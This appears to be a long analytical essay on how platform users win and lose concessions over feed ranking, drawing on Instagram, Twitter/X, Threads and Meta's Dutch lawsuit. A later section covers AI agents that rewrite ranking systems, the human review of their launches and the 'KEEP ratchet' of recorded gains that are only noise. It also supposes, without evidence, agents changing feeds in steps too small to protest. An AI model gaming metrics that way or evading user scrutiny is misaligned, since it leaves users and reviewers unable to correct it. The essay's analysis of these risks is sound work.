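| Too many recommended posts | Too few of them delighted people | Cut them temporarily |
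| More video and fewer photos | People were sharing and watching more video, and had been for years | Kept its course |
| Posts reaching too few people | Users usually blamed the wrong cause | Announced no change, but promised to do more for small creators |

Instagram gave way completely only on the design, where usage data supported the complaint. The same celebrities and the same petition won no concession on video, where Mosseri accepted the comparison with News Feed. If Jenner's influence had decided the matter, Instagram would have had as much reason to give way on video, since her meme did not distinguish between the two.

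Researchers have found confusion similar to what he describes in his account of the fourth complaint, though that account may sound like an excuse. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), based on design workshops with social media users, found that people could not connect their actions to changes in their feeds and made up theories to explain the changes, much as the crypto posters on X did when they suspected shadowbanning. Clicks are also a poor guide to what people want when they don't know how a click will affect their feeds.

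Mosseri is the only source for the usage data, and he gave no figures. An executive would rather say that he had followed the evidence than that he had given in to the Kardashians. According to Tubefilter, he claimed that Instagram had been reassessing the design before the Kardashians complained, and noted that he had recorded his video before he saw their posts. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because he told Platformer that he made the video in response to a meme already spreading on Instagram, so ordinary users' complaints had reached him before he recorded it. On the other hand, admitting that a new product is performing badly is embarrassing, and few executives would do so if it weren't true.

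The protest may have affected when Instagram ended the test more than whether it did. A company with disappointing results from a small test can wait a few months, adjust the design and try again, but the uproar made waiting harder. Instagram had little to lose by ending the test, because most users had never had the new design and the company was earning nothing from it.

Recommended posts, by contrast, were central to Meta's answer to TikTok. Zuckerberg said people had spent 30% more time watching Reels in the latest quarter. On the day of the retreat, Meta also announced that a new AI recommendation model had raised viewing time in Facebook's Reels player by 15%, Social Media Today reported. Mosseri called the cut in recommendations a pause until the ranking improved and said he was confident their share would grow again, which it later did.

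## What platforms give back, and what makes it last

In July 2022, Instagram responded to a user protest by dropping its full-screen design but only pausing the growth of recommended posts, which was a much weaker commitment. How long a concession lasts depends on what the company would gain by undoing it and how easily it can do so.

### Six kinds of concession

Suppose an app has a million users and earns $1 a month from each. A new ranking raises this to $1.10, which brings in an extra $100,000 a month, but users protest. The table lists six concessions the company could offer, from easiest to hardest to undo. It is based on the assumptions that only 2% of users ever change a setting and that making half the ranking change would bring in half the extra revenue.

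| Concession | Monthly gain the company keeps | How the company could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $0, then $100,000 when the pause ends | Wait |
| Reduced dose (half the change) | $50,000 | Raise the dose in small steps |
| Optional setting (new ranking unless a user switches it off) | $98,000 | Hide the setting or make it reset |
| Default setting (old ranking unless a user switches to the new one) | $2,000 | Prompt users to switch, or switch them all |
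| Full reversal | $0 | Launch the change again |
| Legal duty | Depends on the duty | Win in court or get the law changed |

A concession that costs a platform a lot may not last. A company that fully reverses a change loses everything it gained from it, but it can try again a year later. A legal duty is hard to escape, but complying costs little if the law requires only an optional setting. In 2009, Facebook promised binding votes, which offered users a say in decisions rather than the reversal of one change, but it abolished the votes within four years.

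### Why an optional setting costs so little

In the example, an optional setting costs the company $2,000 a month. If the company offers the same two rankings but makes the old one the default, it loses $98,000. Users can choose either ranking in both cases, and almost all of the difference comes from people who never change the default.

The people who look for the setting are mostly those who minded the change most, so a setting also weakens the protest. In the earlier example of weak and strong rivals, 4,000 people protested, and the company had to back down if more than 3,000 did. A setting that satisfied 1,500 of them would leave 2,500 protesters, and the company could keep the change for everyone else. Hirschman's small rival also weakens protest by drawing off the most demanding customers, but a company that offers a setting keeps those customers.

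Platforms rarely publish how many people use such settings. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to measure how often people switch to a feed that doesn't profile them. The best figures are for a related case, Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, which came up in a trial of Meta in August 2026. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, internal documents showed that 1.8% adopted Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling, and 8.7% adopted Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night.

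Low adoption doesn't prove that people didn't want the tools. Meta reported in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, although these were the few who had looked for them. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on the tools, testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find. He said Meta's leadership had not approved turning it on by default for younger teenagers, and that turning the safety features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Mosseri replied that use had improved since, and that Meta had later made the features the default in its Teen Accounts.

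More people might use a chronological feed than a reminder to stop scrolling, especially if the feed has its own tab. But companies have the same reason not to make it the default, since people spend less time on such feeds.

### What became of three concessions

Instagram's cut in recommended posts lasted less than two years. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations made up about 30% of what people saw on Facebook, as he had forecast, and more than half on Instagram. Even if Instagram's share had been only 15% in July 2022 and had risen evenly, it would have grown by less than two percentage points a month. Most people wouldn't notice a rise that gradual, and it would give them no particular date or event to petition against.

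Users took longer to win a chronological feed from Instagram. *Instagram Tweaks Its Feed to Show Newer Posts First Again* (Meyer, 2018) reported that in March 2018, two years after the first petition, Instagram began to favour newer posts while still ranking the feed. In March 2022 it added two newest-first feeds, one for all the accounts a person follows and one for a list of favourites. CBS News' *Instagram debuts new features* called this a victory for users after years of complaints. But Mosseri had promised a chronological option at a US Senate hearing in December 2021, so pressure from lawmakers may have mattered more than the complaints.

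Instagram never withdrew this option but made it inconvenient to use. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* that users could reach the feed only through a menu behind the Instagram logo, and that they lost direct access to their messages if they chose it. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, adds that the app went back to the profiled feed whenever the user closed it, so users had to choose again each time they opened it.

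Twitter has changed its chronological feed more often. It began ranking posts in 2016 and brought back a newest-first option in 2018. In March 2022 it tried to put the ranked feed first for everyone but reversed the change within days. In January 2023 it introduced two tabs, "For You" and "Following", and at first the app always opened on "For You". After more complaints, the company made the app remember the last tab used. According to the University of St. Gallen, "Following" at that time showed only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In November 2025 X began using Grok to rank that tab as well and made chronological order a setting inside it, so users still have the tab they defended for years, but it is no longer chronological by default.

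A company gains every month from having undone a concession, while protest is strongest in the week of a change. The people who won the concession have to keep checking that it still works, and most of them cannot measure whether it does.

### Telling the feed what to show

The newest concession is a box where users can describe what they want to see. On Threads, it grew out of joke posts addressed to "Dear algorithm", in which users complained about irrelevant recommendations. Meta made this a feature in February 2026, as Small (2026) recounts in *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature*. Users write "Dear Algo" in a public post and say what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes that person's feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change. Meta launched the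 feature in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

Meta's *User Control* also lists "Your Algorithm", a setting where people enter topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram introduced it for Reels in December 2025, and Facebook added a chatbot prompt to its version in October 2026. In *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that it covers the main feed and Reels and takes effect immediately, and that Facebook may ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as interesting or not.

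Like Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, a request of this kind changes one person's feed and leaves the formula alone. In the earlier example of two competing posts, a stranger's clip of a clever repair scored 0.48 and beat a friend's photograph on 0.42. Suppose the person asks for fewer repair videos and the system halves the clip's score to 0.24. The photograph moves up, until a stranger's cooking clip with a score of 0.47 takes first place. The person wanted friends before strangers and got a different kind of stranger. To get what they wanted, the company would have to lower the weight on copied links or cap the share of recommended posts, and neither is a topic. (Meta hasn't published how it applies the requests, so the halving is a guess.)

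Plain-language requests address the problem that people's clicks can misrepresent what they want. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) recommends such requests because people habitually click on poor but addictive posts, and the ranking then shows them more of these posts. In that proposal, a user's settings list their past instructions, and the user can strengthen, weaken or revise each one at any time. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, the instructions come from the reflective self.

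Dear Algo differs from this on the most important point, because its requests expire after three days. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that this limit might change, that requests need approval, and that Threads labels the posts it shows because of them. He also said that people who engage a lot with those posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, so the effect of their engagement can outlast the request. Someone who asks for fewer diet videos but watches the ones that get through will probably see more of them by the end of the week. Users also have to make their requests in public.

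Nobody outside Meta seems to have published a test of whether these features do what people ask. The nearest evidence is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok's buttons. The researchers ran the app on simulated phones with accounts they controlled. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied the account's history onto new accounts so that they could treat identical accounts differently. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested". Some of the copies then went back to watching the topic for a final 200 videos. The researchers repeated this five times for each topic.

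Skipping and marking both reduced the unwanted videos. Marking usually worked better, although TikTok puts the button for it in the share menu or behind a long press. But when accounts began watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. TikTok could answer that someone who watches cooking videos again has changed their mind, and for some people that would be right. But a person trying to break a habit would want their earlier instruction to outweigh one evening's lapse.

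With these tools, a user who once complained to the company that its feed was bad now tells the software to adjust one feed. This is similar to the mute buttons that Frey and Schneider compared to pressure valves. Because Dear Algo requests are public and people can copy them, Meta could still learn something about its formula from a thousand reposts of the same request, but it has no duty to respond.

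### Duties set by law

Users can also ask the state to require changes they can't get from the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes such requirements on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fabbri identifies three relevant articles. Article 38 requires a feed option that doesn't use profiling, meaning predictions from a person's data. Article 27 requires platforms to make the choice of feed easy to reach and change, and Article 25 bans manipulative design. The Act doesn't require the unprofiled feed to be the default or to be chronological, though press reports, including Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), often describe it as chronological.

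Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tested these duties in court. In April 2025 it and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator about Meta's feeds. When Meta refused Bits of Freedom's demands, the group asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order. On 2 October 2025 the court found Meta in breach of Articles 27 and 38. It ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when the user moves around the app or closes it, and to make the choice easy to reach on several screens where it wasn't. The judge reasoned that a person who opens another part of the app hasn't decided to go back to a profiled feed, and that having to choose again every time is tiring.

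Meta argued that any order should end with the Dutch election of 29 October, and that it would need six to twelve months to comply. Fabbri points out that, together, these arguments meant Meta would never have to comply. The appeal court gave Meta until 31 December, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling. About 4% of Facebook and Instagram users were not due to get them until mid-March.

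The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to a limit of €5 million that Meta would have reached in 50 days. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal doubled the limit in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so even €10 million is less than an hour's revenue. Meta may have complied more because of the fines regulators can impose under the Act, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

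The order binds Meta only to what its wording requires. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted a small downward arrow on Instagram's home screen as a clear enough sign that other feeds were available. It also set aside the complaint that people who choose the unprofiled feed lose useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had not tied a specific demand to it. Checking compliance took the group months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") describes how Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions, so testers couldn't tell whether they were seeing an experiment, a fault or non-compliance. In August 2026 the group concluded that Meta now seemed to comply.

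The case isn't over. Meta dropped its objections to the finding of a breach from this appeal, but said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. Fabbri expects that a win there could return Dutch users to the version other Europeans have. The order covers only the Netherlands. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

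Elsewhere in the EU, enforcement depends largely on the Commission and on the yearly audits that large platforms must arrange. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors tested the feed options. YouTube's auditors said they had checked recommendations before and after changing the settings, and that the settings made a difference. TikTok's said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether the options had changed recommendations properly throughout the period. Meta's checked that the option was available and easy to reach, and a platform can pass that kind of check even if the option barely changes its recommendations.

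Australia passed its Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. The government's "My Feed, My Way" plan will require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*. Some early reports instead described the plan as a switch to chronological defaults. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had wanted platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone an algorithmic feed, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*.

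A notice that everyone must answer falls between an optional setting and a default. If 40% of users in the example chose the old ranking, the company would lose $40,000 a month, 20 times as much as with a setting that people have to find. The result will depend largely on how the choice is worded, what happens to people who ignore the notice, and whether the app asks again.

The law takes effect 12 months after its passage and lets people over 16 choose their feed, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*. Fines can reach 5% of worldwide turnover or about A$109 million, whichever is greater, and users can sue. How the feed choice will work is less settled. According to the law firm Mallesons, the September draft didn't contain the choice itself and would leave it to the communications minister, who could require "user empowerment tools". Information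 Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* still describes the passed law in terms of such tools. HeadTopics' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Bill With Greens Support* reports that the opposition Coalition and the One Nation party have said they would repeal the law.

*Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that the law also requires platforms to notify regulators before making significant changes that could create new risks of harm, including through addictive design. Users normally learn of a ranking change after its launch, when the company already has something to lose by withdrawing it.

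### The main cases compared

The table lists the main disputes from the earlier sections, with the Twitter feed described above. The Reddit dispute was about charges for outside apps, not ranking.

| Case | Who could leave | Who complained | Rival present | Usage data | Concession | Two or more years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook News Feed, 2006 | Few students wanted to | Over 744,000 in one group | Myspace | Use rose | Privacy settings | Feed still central |
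| Digg redesign, 2010 | Most users | Members, on the front page | Reddit | Audience shrank | Some features restored | Sold for a small sum |
| Instagram ranked feed, 2016 | Few, because of friends | Hundreds of thousands of signers | Snapchat | Ranked feeds held people longer in later trials | None at first | Newer posts favoured in 2018, optional feed in 2022 |
| Snapchat redesign, 2018 | Celebrities and many young users | Over 1.2 million signers, Kylie Jenner | Instagram | Daily users fell | Partial redesign | Daily users well above 2018 |
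| Twitter's ranked feed put first, March 2022 | Few | Readers of the newest-first feed | None close | Newest-first readers saw fewer posts | Reversal within days | Newest-first tab remained, AI-ranked from late 2025 |
| Instagram full-screen test, 2022 | Users could cut back | Petition, celebrities | TikTok | Poor, according to Mosseri | Test ended | Not revived as the main feed |
| Instagram recommended posts, 2022 | The same users | The same protest | TikTok | Time on Reels rose | Temporary cut | Over half of what people saw by 2024 |
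| Reddit app charges, 2023 | Some app users | App users, moderators | Lemmy, very small | No measurable fall | None on the price | Charges remained |
| Threads recommended posts, 2024 | Most, on a new platform | Users, for over a year | Bluesky | Not published | More posts from followed accounts | Formula still Meta's, Dear Algo added |
| X missing friends, 2026 | Few, because of audiences | Crypto posters and others | Bluesky, Threads | Replies rose after the fix | Repair | Too early to tell |

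Clark, Golder and Golder's game explains four of these cases well. Users of Facebook in 2006, Instagram in 2016 and Reddit in 2023 couldn't threaten to cost the company more than the change would earn, and each company kept its change. Threads users could easily have moved to Bluesky, and they got much of what they asked for.

Digg's users could credibly threaten to leave and the company depended on them, yet it launched the redesign and restored too little. In the game, a company understands its own position, which Digg's managers evidently didn't. Snap made concessions only after people had begun to use the app less, which is closer to Hirschman's original account, in which a moderate loss of customers alerts managers to a problem. X repaired its feeds without any visible threat from users to leave, because the repair raised use. Twitter's quick retreat in March 2022 is the hardest to explain,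 since it had no close rival and the newest-first feed held people's attention less well. Perhaps the new layout earned too little to be worth defending.

Some of the agreement comes from how the table describes the cases. Nobody measured in advance who could leave, so that column relies partly on who later left. Using outcomes as inputs can make a model look accurate at predicting them.

The choice of cases introduces a larger bias. Nine of the ten rows eventually record some concession, but companies give way far less often than that. Suppose users mount 1,000 campaigns, companies make concessions in 50, and people remember 40% of the successes and 2% of the failures. The record then contains 20 successes and 19 failures, so a true success rate of 5% looks like about 50%. Digg is famous because it collapsed, and Snapchat because a celebrity seemed to move its share price. The table also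 leaves out every change that a company dropped before launch because it feared how users would react, which biases the record the other way.

For that reason, the two Instagram rows from 2022 are more informative than any count of the whole table. Both involved the same company, protesters and rival, but the usage data and the lasting result differed.

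## How AI-run ranking changes the power to leave and to complain

In all the disputes compared above, employees designed the change and managers decided whether to withdraw it. AI systems now do part of this work. On X and other large platforms, a large model predicts how each person will respond to each post. Some companies also use AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps) to propose, test and adjust the ranking. The prediction model makes it harder to explain why a feed has changed, and the agents can change it more often and in smaller steps than people could.

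### Agents that rewrite the ranking

When Twitter published its code in 2023, the ranking used hundreds of features that engineers had built by hand. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post from May 2026, a post that a user had reported got a weight of about −369, while a reply that the author engaged with got +75. A transformer has since replaced all of the hand-built features, although engineers still set the weights, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation of the current code.

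YouTube has automated part of the engineers' job. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that run on Google's Gemini models. The first runs every five minutes to write possible changes to the ranking model, launch training jobs and score the results on past data. The second runs once a day. It tests the most promising candidates on some live users, collects the results and ends the tests that perform poorly. Both agents read a shared journal of everything the system has tried.

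The agents changed the training method, redesigned part of the neural network and rewrote the reward, the formula that defines a good recommendation. For the reward, an agent searched user logs for patterns and proposed a new signal of whether a person is actively engaging with content on the site. YouTube launched a version that multiplied the old formula by a term built from this signal. This is a bigger change than editing one of X's weights because it alters the effect of every other term in the formula.

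The new reward raised YouTube's site-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. These gains are small, as most are on a mature platform. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of the previous six months' launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the local one. Experiments rose from between one and ten a week to around a hundred, and the language models cost about $20,000 over six months. Wang and colleagues work for Google and do not name the metrics, so outsiders can't check what the agents improved.

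Other companies have built similar systems. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe one for DASHEN, the Chinese company NetEase's gaming-community app. The system's agents read research, debate proposals, write code and test it on past data. They completed 1,586 trials in several months, and nine launches showed gains with live users. Each trial cost 3 to 4 yuan in language-model use, well under a dollar. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that works only on ad ranking. With its help, three engineers proposed improvements to eight models, work that would have taken sixteen engineers at the previous two per model. *MLE Agents* (2026) reports gains with live users from designs that the team had never tried.

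### What people still decide

The four descriptions draw the line between agents and people in different places.

| System | What the agents do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube video ranking (Wang and colleagues) | Propose and train changes, rewrite the reward, run and end live tests | The starting idea, the metrics and limits, the final review |
| DASHEN feeds (Zhang and colleagues) | Research, code, train and test on past data | Which changes get a live test, and which launch |
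| Meta's advertisement ranking (Meta) | Suggest and run experiments, repair failures | The plan, the computing budget, access, final approval |
| Large-scale recommendation (*MLE Agents*) | Suggest and build model changes | The objective, changes of direction, the final review, the live test |

In all four, people choose the goal and can stop a launch. At YouTube, they set the goal by giving the agents a ranked list of metrics and limits, such as a maximum rise of 1% in a certain metric. A user who dislikes the result would need somebody to change that list or overrule the agent, and the engineers who could overrule it judge by metrics the agent collected.

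Their review matters because agents can mistake noise for progress. Zhang and colleagues call one form of this the "KEEP ratchet". Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each measurement is typically off by about 0.1% in either direction. The agent keeps any change that beats the best score so far. It will keep four or five of the changes and record a total gain of about 0.25%, although the feed is no better. Live tests catch many such errors, and users could also catch them by saying that the feed has not improved.

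### Many small changes instead of one

Users noticed Instagram's full-screen test because the app looked different overnight. Nobody outside YouTube could have noticed a change that moved a metric by 0.17%. If a feed changes through a hundred steps that small, users have no launch to protest, just as they had none when Instagram's share of recommended posts gradually rose after 2022.

A platform can also remove users' threat to leave by changing the feed in small steps. In the earlier game, the photographers valued their old feed at 1, the new one at 0 and leaving at 0.3. The app made the whole change at once, so their threat to leave was credible and they got the old feed back. Suppose the app instead makes the same change in 50 steps, each of which lowers the feed's value to them by 0.02. After 35 steps the feed is still worth 0.3, so they have never had a reason to leave and have no credible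 threat to make, but the company has 70% of the gain. Complaining about any single step would not have been worthwhile either, because it would have won back 0.02 and taken effort worth 0.1.

The company could have done the same with one smaller change if it had known how much the photographers would gain by leaving. It can learn this through frequent small experiments. An AI agent that tracks how many people return each week can keep adjusting the ranking until people start to leave, then undo the last change.

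No published evidence shows that a platform's agents have done this. YouTube's agents pursue metrics meant to capture long-term satisfaction, and if those metrics work well, the agents should stop long before users are ready to leave. A public log of changes would also give users back the date and description they need to protest a change. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish X's code every month with notes on what had changed. The notes in one later update listed new sources of posts, including advertisements, topics and prompts, which is more useful to engineers than to users.

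### Complaints about a model that nobody can read

Complaints work partly by showing a company what is wrong, and AI-run ranking makes the cause harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thinks that X's 2026 code is less transparent than it looks. In earlier versions, a reader could see a preference for Musk's posts in the code. In a transformer, any such preference lies in the numbers learned in training, so reading the code won't reveal it. Outsiders have to show a bias by experiment, as Milli and colleagues did with Twitter's political posts.

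The company is in a similar position. "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements," Musk wrote on 20 January 2026, according to LexisNexis. At the time, users across the political spectrum were complaining about lost reach, and others about poor posts filling their feeds. Users could describe these problems, but an engineer could not look up which rule had caused them because the system no longer had those rules.

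X eventually traced one complaint to its ranking having no data on which users follow each other. Engineers can still notice a missing input, but it is harder to find something a model has learned wrongly from complete inputs. Once they find the problem, they can retrain the model, change its reward, or add a hand-written rule. Social Media Today observed that platforms now have to add such rules to make sure people see the accounts they chose to follow, which used to be the point of following.

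Language models could also make complaints more informative. A company that receives 100,000 angry messages can have a model sort them by subject in an afternoon. Agents could use complaints directly. Wang and colleagues count around a hundred signals, including survey answers, that a reward could include.

However, an agent would learn to use complaints only as far as they help it predict its metrics. Suppose people who complain about strangers in their replies are twice as likely as others to stop using the app within six months. The agent will learn to show them fewer strangers. If another group complains just as much but never leaves, the agent will learn to ignore its complaints. A human manager might be embarrassed by those complaints or see that they were fair, but an automated system of this kind would treat voice as a forecast of exit. The families in the photo app, who have nowhere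 to go, would then lose their one advantage, which was that the company couldn't tell whether they were bluffing about leaving.

### The effect on L, E and c

The table shows how AI might change the three quantities in Clark, Golder and Golder's game (L for keeping a group, E for leaving and c for complaining) and how good the evidence is for each change.

| Quantity | Possible effect of AI | Evidence |
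|---|---|---|
| L for creators | Falls if generated posts can take their place | Guessed |
| L for the audience | Holds while advertisers pay for human attention | Argued |
| L for staff | Falls as agents do their work | Measured by Meta for advertisements, guessed for feeds |
| E | Falls if a rival lacks the user's history | Argued |
| E | Rises if an assistant can move an account to a rival | Guessed |
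| c | Falls when users can type requests | Argued |

Creators have the most to lose. In the earlier example, a star's viewing time was worth $20,000 a month, and the company gave in because other posts could fill only three quarters of that time. If generated posts could fill 95% of it, the company would lose only $1,000 when the star left, against the $4,000 it earned from the change. L would be 0.25 and the star would get nothing. Whether viewers would accept generated posts is unknown, and it probably differs by type of post. A generated clip of a clever repair may do as well as a real one, but people followed Kylie Jenner because they were interested in her personally.

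Generated activity is a much poorer substitute for an audience, because advertisers want to reach people who can buy things. Programs that read and reply to posts can make a platform look busy, but they also drive people away, as the bots on X did in January. Agents that run a hundred live experiments a week also need human users to test on. They need many users, but it doesn't matter which ones, so this dependence helps a large group and does little for a small one.

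The game doesn't include staff, so they are easy to overlook. An engineer who works on ranking can pass on a friend's complaint, object in a meeting, leak a document or resign. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook and Instagram comes from the internal messages and testimony of people in such jobs. If three engineers replace sixteen, the company has fewer employees who might object and can more easily do without those who do.

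Stored history makes leaving harder if a new service takes a long time to learn what a person likes. In the worked example of the redesigned platform, a user needed about 44% of her contacts on the rival before moving was worthwhile. If losing her history raised the penalty for moving from 0.5 to 1.5, she would need about 56%. But losing this history may matter little for feeds, because X's model uses the last 128 posts a person responded to, and a keen user could respond to that many on a rival within days. The rival would still need plenty of other people's data to train on. History matters more for an AI assistant that has spent two years learning how someone works.

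Typed requests such as Dear Algo lower c, but only for changes to a person's own feed. Language models also make it nearly effortless to write a complaint to the company, a regulator or a newspaper. The company will then learn less from each complaint, as in the game, and may stop believing that a person is behind it. X may already have mistaken crypto enthusiasts who were writing their own posts for bots.

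### The argument from gradual disempowerment

These effects on L are a small example of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. In *Position*, they argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Their argument, which they first made in January 2025, has five steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because laws and elections make them, and partly because they can't work without people's labour, thought and cooperation.
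2. AI can increasingly supply the labour and thought.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A state that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, for example, has little incentive to keep them represented.
4. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. AI also gives states more power over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for people to organise and resist.
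5. The loss could become global and permanent. Building each AI system to do what its designers intend would not prevent it, because the trouble lies in what institutions have reason to do.

In Clark, Golder and Golder's terms, the third step says that L falls below 1 and the government becomes autonomous.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that AI could weaken most people's influence, but argues that some people would keep theirs. Owners of capital would still receive income after wages disappeared, and as the main customers for culture they would decide what sells, even if AI made all of it. The heads of governments and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes therefore treat concentrated power as the likelier danger. They give a rough guess that everyone losing power, even though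 AI systems do what people want, is a tenth as likely as either concentrated power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. They add that handing decisions to a well-designed AI could be good for people, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

*Also very rough response*, a comment apparently written by one of the paper's authors, disputes the claim about wealth. The writer argues that Musk is the richest person in the world, yet his mind is still often full of ideas that are bad for him. The writer adds that formal power does not always remain real power, since much of what happens in the United Kingdom is done in the name of a king who decides little of it.

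Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. He argues that its feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people who feel threatened organise, form blocs and demand rules. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who bargained over AI in 2023. He also expects reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that someone has taken away. He predicts different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China.

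Feeds are a good place to test these claims, because software has chosen what people see there for years. A platform needs people as its audience, as suppliers of posts and as staff. The need for friends as suppliers has already fallen a long way, since strangers' posts now make up more than half of what people see on Instagram. Those strangers were mostly human when this happened, so the third step of the argument requires only a system that can swap one supplier for another, not AI-made posts. If the judge in the Meta case was right about the decline in public posting, the platform's reduced reliance on friends' posts may be an effect of that decline as well as a cause.

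The reply about customers is weaker for feeds than it might be for a shop. People give a feed attention rather than money, and what holds their attention can differ from what they would choose on reflection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives TikTok as a case in which AI already exploits people's weaknesses, but expects people to adapt, because those who use it badly will visibly do worse and others will copy those who flourish. The students studied by Bursztyn and colleagues are evidence against this, because for them copying a wiser friend would have meant missing out alone.

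It is less clear whether people can respond in time. The European rules on feeds and the Dutch ruling against Meta responded to a slow problem, but they came many years after Facebook began ranking its feed. Facebook's binding votes fit the comment about kings better, since users kept a formal power but could never meet the conditions for using it. The engineers who review an agent's launches could end up in a similar position if there are too many to examine and the metrics are always good.

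Platforms also became less responsive to users before any of them had AI agents. In Steinsson's account, the platforms' age and dominance were enough to cause this. If users lose more influence over the next few years, AI will be one of several possible explanations.

### The protest over GPT-4o

Jedlička expects people to fight back, and one group of AI users has done so. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. People protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the protest and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

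Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English posts on X, from 381 accounts, that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers sorted all of them into ten overlapping categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had given their chatbot a name, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

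Lai then counted words and phrases to see which posts demanded rights, such as a say in which model to use. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% demanded rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Expressions of grief and friendship were not clearly more common in the posts that mentioned losing a choice. Lai reads this as a sign that reactance turned private losses into public claims.

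The finding is suggestive but rests on very few posts. Among the 41 posts with the next strongest language, the share was 14.6%, no higher than average. The phrases for lost choice and for rights also deal with much the same subject, so some overlap was likely whatever people felt. The 381 accounts posted under a hashtag about keeping the model, so they can't be taken to represent everyone who lost it.

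Lai also draws on Hirschman. Few of the posts were about moving to another company's chatbot, because people thought of their companion as existing only on OpenAI's system. They could not take it with them, so they had only voice. This is loyalty in Hirschman's sense, and it seems to have worked in both ways Gehlbach described, as a tax on exit and a subsidy to voice. But people who had already switched to a rival had little reason to post under #Keep4o, so few of the posts would have come from them, however many there were.

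ChatGPT differs from a social feed in ways that should have helped the protesters. Many of its users pay, so OpenAI loses money as soon as they cancel, as Hirschman's firms did when customers left. Users can also switch to another chatbot without waiting for their friends to switch. And OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o for the people who wanted it while everyone else used GPT-5, whereas a company that restores an old ranking formula usually has to do so for all its users. If the old model cost $1 million a month to run and each subscriber paid $20 a month, keeping it would save money if more than 50,000 subscribers would otherwise cancel. In the first days of an uproar, OpenAI could not have known whether that many would.

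The concession lasted about six months. At the end of January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's following, because most users do not pay and only paying users could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. OpenAI could not tell from the original protest how many people would really miss the model, but once users could select it, the company could count each day how many did. Supporters of GPT-4o protested again in February, but OpenAI did not bring it back.

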